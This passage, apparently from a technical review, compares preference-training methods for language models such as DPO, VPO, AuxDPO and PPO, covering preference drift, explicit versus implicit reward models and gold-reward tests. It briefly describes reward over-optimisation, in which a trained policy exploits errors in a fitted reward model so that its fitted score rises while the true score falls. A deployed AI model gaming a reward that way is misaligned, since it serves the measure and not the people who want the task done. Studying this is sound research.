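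Two countries did worst before any preference training, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model. In the bandit, by contrast, the disadvantage came from group sizes and from which pairs each group compared. The language-model test also leaves out the worst-group optimality gap, the one measure on which robust IPO sometimes did worse than ordinary IPO in the bandit.

**Simulated drift.** Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They built three kinds of dataset, each with 100 time steps:

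- In the first, survey preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's reward accuracy was above 60%, against about 55% for the methods that ignore time.
- In the second, one published reward model labelled the early comparisons and another the later ones. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81, and the experimenters varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed.
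- In the third, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually. With gradual change, NS-DPO led DPO by more than ten percentage points.

NS-DPO's lead over DPO reached 20 points when preferences changed suddenly, late, and for most labels. When a sudden change affected no more than 70% of the labels, the two methods performed about equally. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help DPO much.

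The discount weights explain much of this. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons carry new labels, so ordinary DPO learns mostly the old preferences when every label changes. With discounting at $\gamma=0.95$, the new labels have 65% of the total weight. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy on the second dataset, which is better than chance but not necessarily good. Reward models assigned the labels both before and after the switch, so these tests avoid one weakness of the bandit, where the new labels were much noisier than the old ones.

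Mei and colleagues tested offline VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each correct answer with three wrong ones and tuned every method on a validation set. VPO did better than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

For online learning, the researchers trained PaLM 2-XXS to summarise text, with a larger PaLM 2 model choosing the better summary. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. The pattern is similar to that in the bandit experiment, where optimism raised regret early and lowered it later.

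The Zephyr-7B test is less favourable to VPO. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of another model. VPO's best length-adjusted win rate over three iterations was 22.53%, against 22.19% for iterative DPO. VPO led by two points after the first iteration but was slightly behind after the second and third. The DPO figures come from another paper, so small differences in training could account for the remaining difference.

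Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to DPO, by fine-tuning all the weights of three language models. They evaluated the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and RewardBench 2, which pairs good answers with bad ones. They trained each model either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with AI ratings. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO.

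The explanation from the bandit may not apply to language models. AuxDPO's penalty favours auxiliary variables whose effects on the policy gradient cancel out. The three-action bandit has only one policy parameter, so many combinations of these variables cancel. A language model has billions of parameters and is trained on perhaps a hundred thousand answers, so the answers' gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. The effects then probably cancel only when every variable is zero. If so, the variables can help only because the penalty is not strictly enforced. They might, for instance, fit labels that the policy cannot, including wrong ones.

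*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* first tested its design on GPT-2 Large, which wrote film reviews that a sentiment classifier scored. In one test, the design chose 175 of 1,000 prompts for labelling. In another, it chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tests, the trained policies earned more reward at a given KL divergence than policies trained on arbitrary pairs.

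For the second model, Pythia-2.8B, the design selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about assistants' answers. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with the ones people had preferred, and the design gave higher win rates at all three sampling temperatures. At 60%, any two selections share at least a third of their pairs, so the advantage comes from the pairs they don't share.

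In the review task, the reference model wrote every candidate response, so choosing pairs arbitrarily is close to the reference-weighted sampling that did poorly in the bandit. The design can choose among these responses but cannot add the rare ones that the tabular version could compare.

The agreement across these papers is encouraging, but the people who proposed each method also tested it. No model of known size exceeds 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The papers also mainly compare variants of direct optimisation, so they don't establish whether using a separate reward model is better than DPO.

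### Reward models against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues made the first direct comparison when they introduced DPO. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, so the reward model cannot be the whole explanation. Incomplete optimisation may have limited PPO's performance, as it probably limited DPO's in the bandit of Li and colleagues.

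Two studies from 2024 favoured PPO over DPO. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found PPO superior after careful tuning, and Ivison and colleagues found that it could beat DPO with a good reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that switching to PPO brought a 2.5% improvement in Ivison and colleagues' study, while better preference data brought 8%. It concludes that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that RLHF can win when PPO is well tuned. These conclusions are compatible, since a small average advantage for PPO can disappear with better data or poor tuning.

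In 2025, Swamy and colleagues cited academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online two-stage methods beat purely offline ones. In an online method, the policy writes new answers during training and a reward model evaluates them. In their own experiments, they trained Pythia models to summarise text, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the offline policy, with one added linear layer, and learned from the same data. This design removes the difference in optimisers that makes the bandit results of Li and colleagues hard to interpret.

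Swamy and colleagues found evidence against three explanations of the online advantage, none of which could account for it alone: better regularisation towards the reference, a computational benefit from sampling the current policy, and the wider range of data available to a reward model. The third is close to Li and colleagues' explanation for their bandit. Swamy and colleagues instead favour an explanation based on the relative simplicity of rewards.

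Their experiments also show that online DPO can be used with a reward model, which labels new answers for training with the DPO loss. In the Zephyr results reported by Mei and colleagues, one pass of DPO gave a length-adjusted win rate of 15.4%, and three further rounds with a reward model's labels raised it to 22.2%. The later rounds used new prompts as well as new answers, so the gain did not come from online sampling alone.

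*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more controlled comparison that looks only at the reward, testing explicit reward models against the implicit rewards of language models. The two can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit rewards generalised worse, especially to data unlike the training set. Razin and colleagues trace this to a heavier reliance on superficial cues from individual tokens.

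In 2026, Shi and colleagues found a similar difference with limited data. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. They ran separate experiments with labels for the better answer and for the safer one. In both, the explicit reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer, although every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data.

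These results support the direction of Li and colleagues' claim, but not their evidence from the bandit with shared features. The exact solutions coincide in that bandit, whereas explicit and implicit rewards in a language model can differ even when both fit the training labels well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends PPO when preference data have limited coverage, if the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost.

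### Can fixed features stand in for fine-tuning?

The last-layer argument for fixed features has some experimental support. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who froze a pre-trained network, fitted rewards to its features, and found that an effective reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of those features. In that setting the reward is both linear and sparse.

Gopalan and colleagues offer a broader argument that lets every layer train. For parameters $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the implicit reward is approximately

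$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid x)}\approx\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

A linearised network uses the gradient at the start of training as a fixed feature vector, with one feature for each weight. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ makes the approximation error as small as desired by keeping the policy near its starting point.

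Typical settings may be outside that range. Son and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 for their language models. At that value, the unrestricted optimal policy multiplies the relative odds of two answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, for each point of difference in reward. The linear approximation could still be good because a log-linear policy is exactly linear at any $\beta$, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

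A linearised network would also have far more features than any testbed. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, while UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 comparisons. A regression with far more features than labels can usually fit every label, so the result would depend on the details of training, as in the neural bandit. The ratio $d_P/n$ in the DPO bound of Nika and colleagues would be about 130,000, so the bound would not usefully constrain performance.

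Another problem with the last-layer approximation appears even with one-token answers. In a comparison between two tokens, the softmax denominators cancel, so DPO changes only the weight vectors of those two tokens. If the training data contain "yes" and "no" but never "sure" or "nope", the implicit rewards of the two unseen words remain equal in every context. An explicit reward model takes the answer as part of its input, so it can score "sure" like "yes" if the frozen network represents the two words similarly.

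This calculation fits the reliance on token-level cues that Razin and colleagues found. The calculation shows that a reward model and a policy can have different features even when every lower layer is frozen. The bandit with mismatched features is therefore a better analogy for a language model than the one with shared features, although its swap of sine and cosine has no counterpart in text.

Shi and colleagues found that RLHF did better than online DPO once half the policy's layers were frozen, which suggests that the lower layers matter too. Linearisation includes the contribution of these layers, which the last-layer approximation ignores. Researchers could test linearisation directly by computing the gradient features before training, fitting the linearised model to the comparisons used for fine-tuning, and checking whether it ranks new answers as the fine-tuned network does.

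### Language models with a known reward

Gold-reward tests don't assume a linear reward, but the true reward is still known. The experimenter treats an existing reward model, the gold model, as the true reward and uses it to label pairs of answers. The experimenter then trains other models on these labels and scores the resulting policies with the gold model. Scoring a policy still requires sampling answers from it.

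Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this approach in 2023 to study over-optimisation. When they trained a policy against a fitted reward model, the fitted score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. This confirms in language models what Zhu and colleagues prove for greedy policies in bandits, that optimisation can exploit errors in regions that the data cover poorly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of the problem rely on synthetic rewards, because human evaluation is too slow and expensive to track a policy throughout training.

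The same paper also runs a test without a gold model. It trains a seven-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, and the model reaches 82.94% accuracy on held-out pairs. It then compares answers from different training checkpoints and converts the win rates into Elo ratings. These ratings can show whether later checkpoints are better than earlier ones, but not how far any of them is from the best policy.

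Shi and colleagues ran their freezing experiments as gold-reward tests too, with a published harmlessness model as the true reward and three seeds. The predicted order held when they restricted only one of the two models. When they restricted both, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

That reward model learned from the dataset's safety labels, whereas the gold model scored the final policies. The two may differ on which answers are safe, so limited capacity might not account for all of RLHF's disadvantage. The gold model is also a GPT-2 Large network, so another GPT-2 Large network can probably represent its reward more easily than it could represent human preferences.

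In another experiment, Shi and colleagues left the policy unrestricted and gave RLHF the gold reward. Exact optimisation should then bring RLHF and online DPO to the same policy. They multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased. Their theorem predicts this, because online DPO follows the true objective less closely when rewards are large. The slope of the logistic function is about 14 times smaller at a reward difference of 4 than at 0.4, so comparisons give less information about the size of large differences.

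The film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues also used GPT-2 Large and a known reward, but offline DPO beat PPO even though PPO had access to that reward. The experiments differ in task, reward scale, data collection and optimiser, and any of these differences could have reversed the ranking of the two methods. Running both methods on both tasks, with the same range of reward scales and enough training for each, would show which difference matters.
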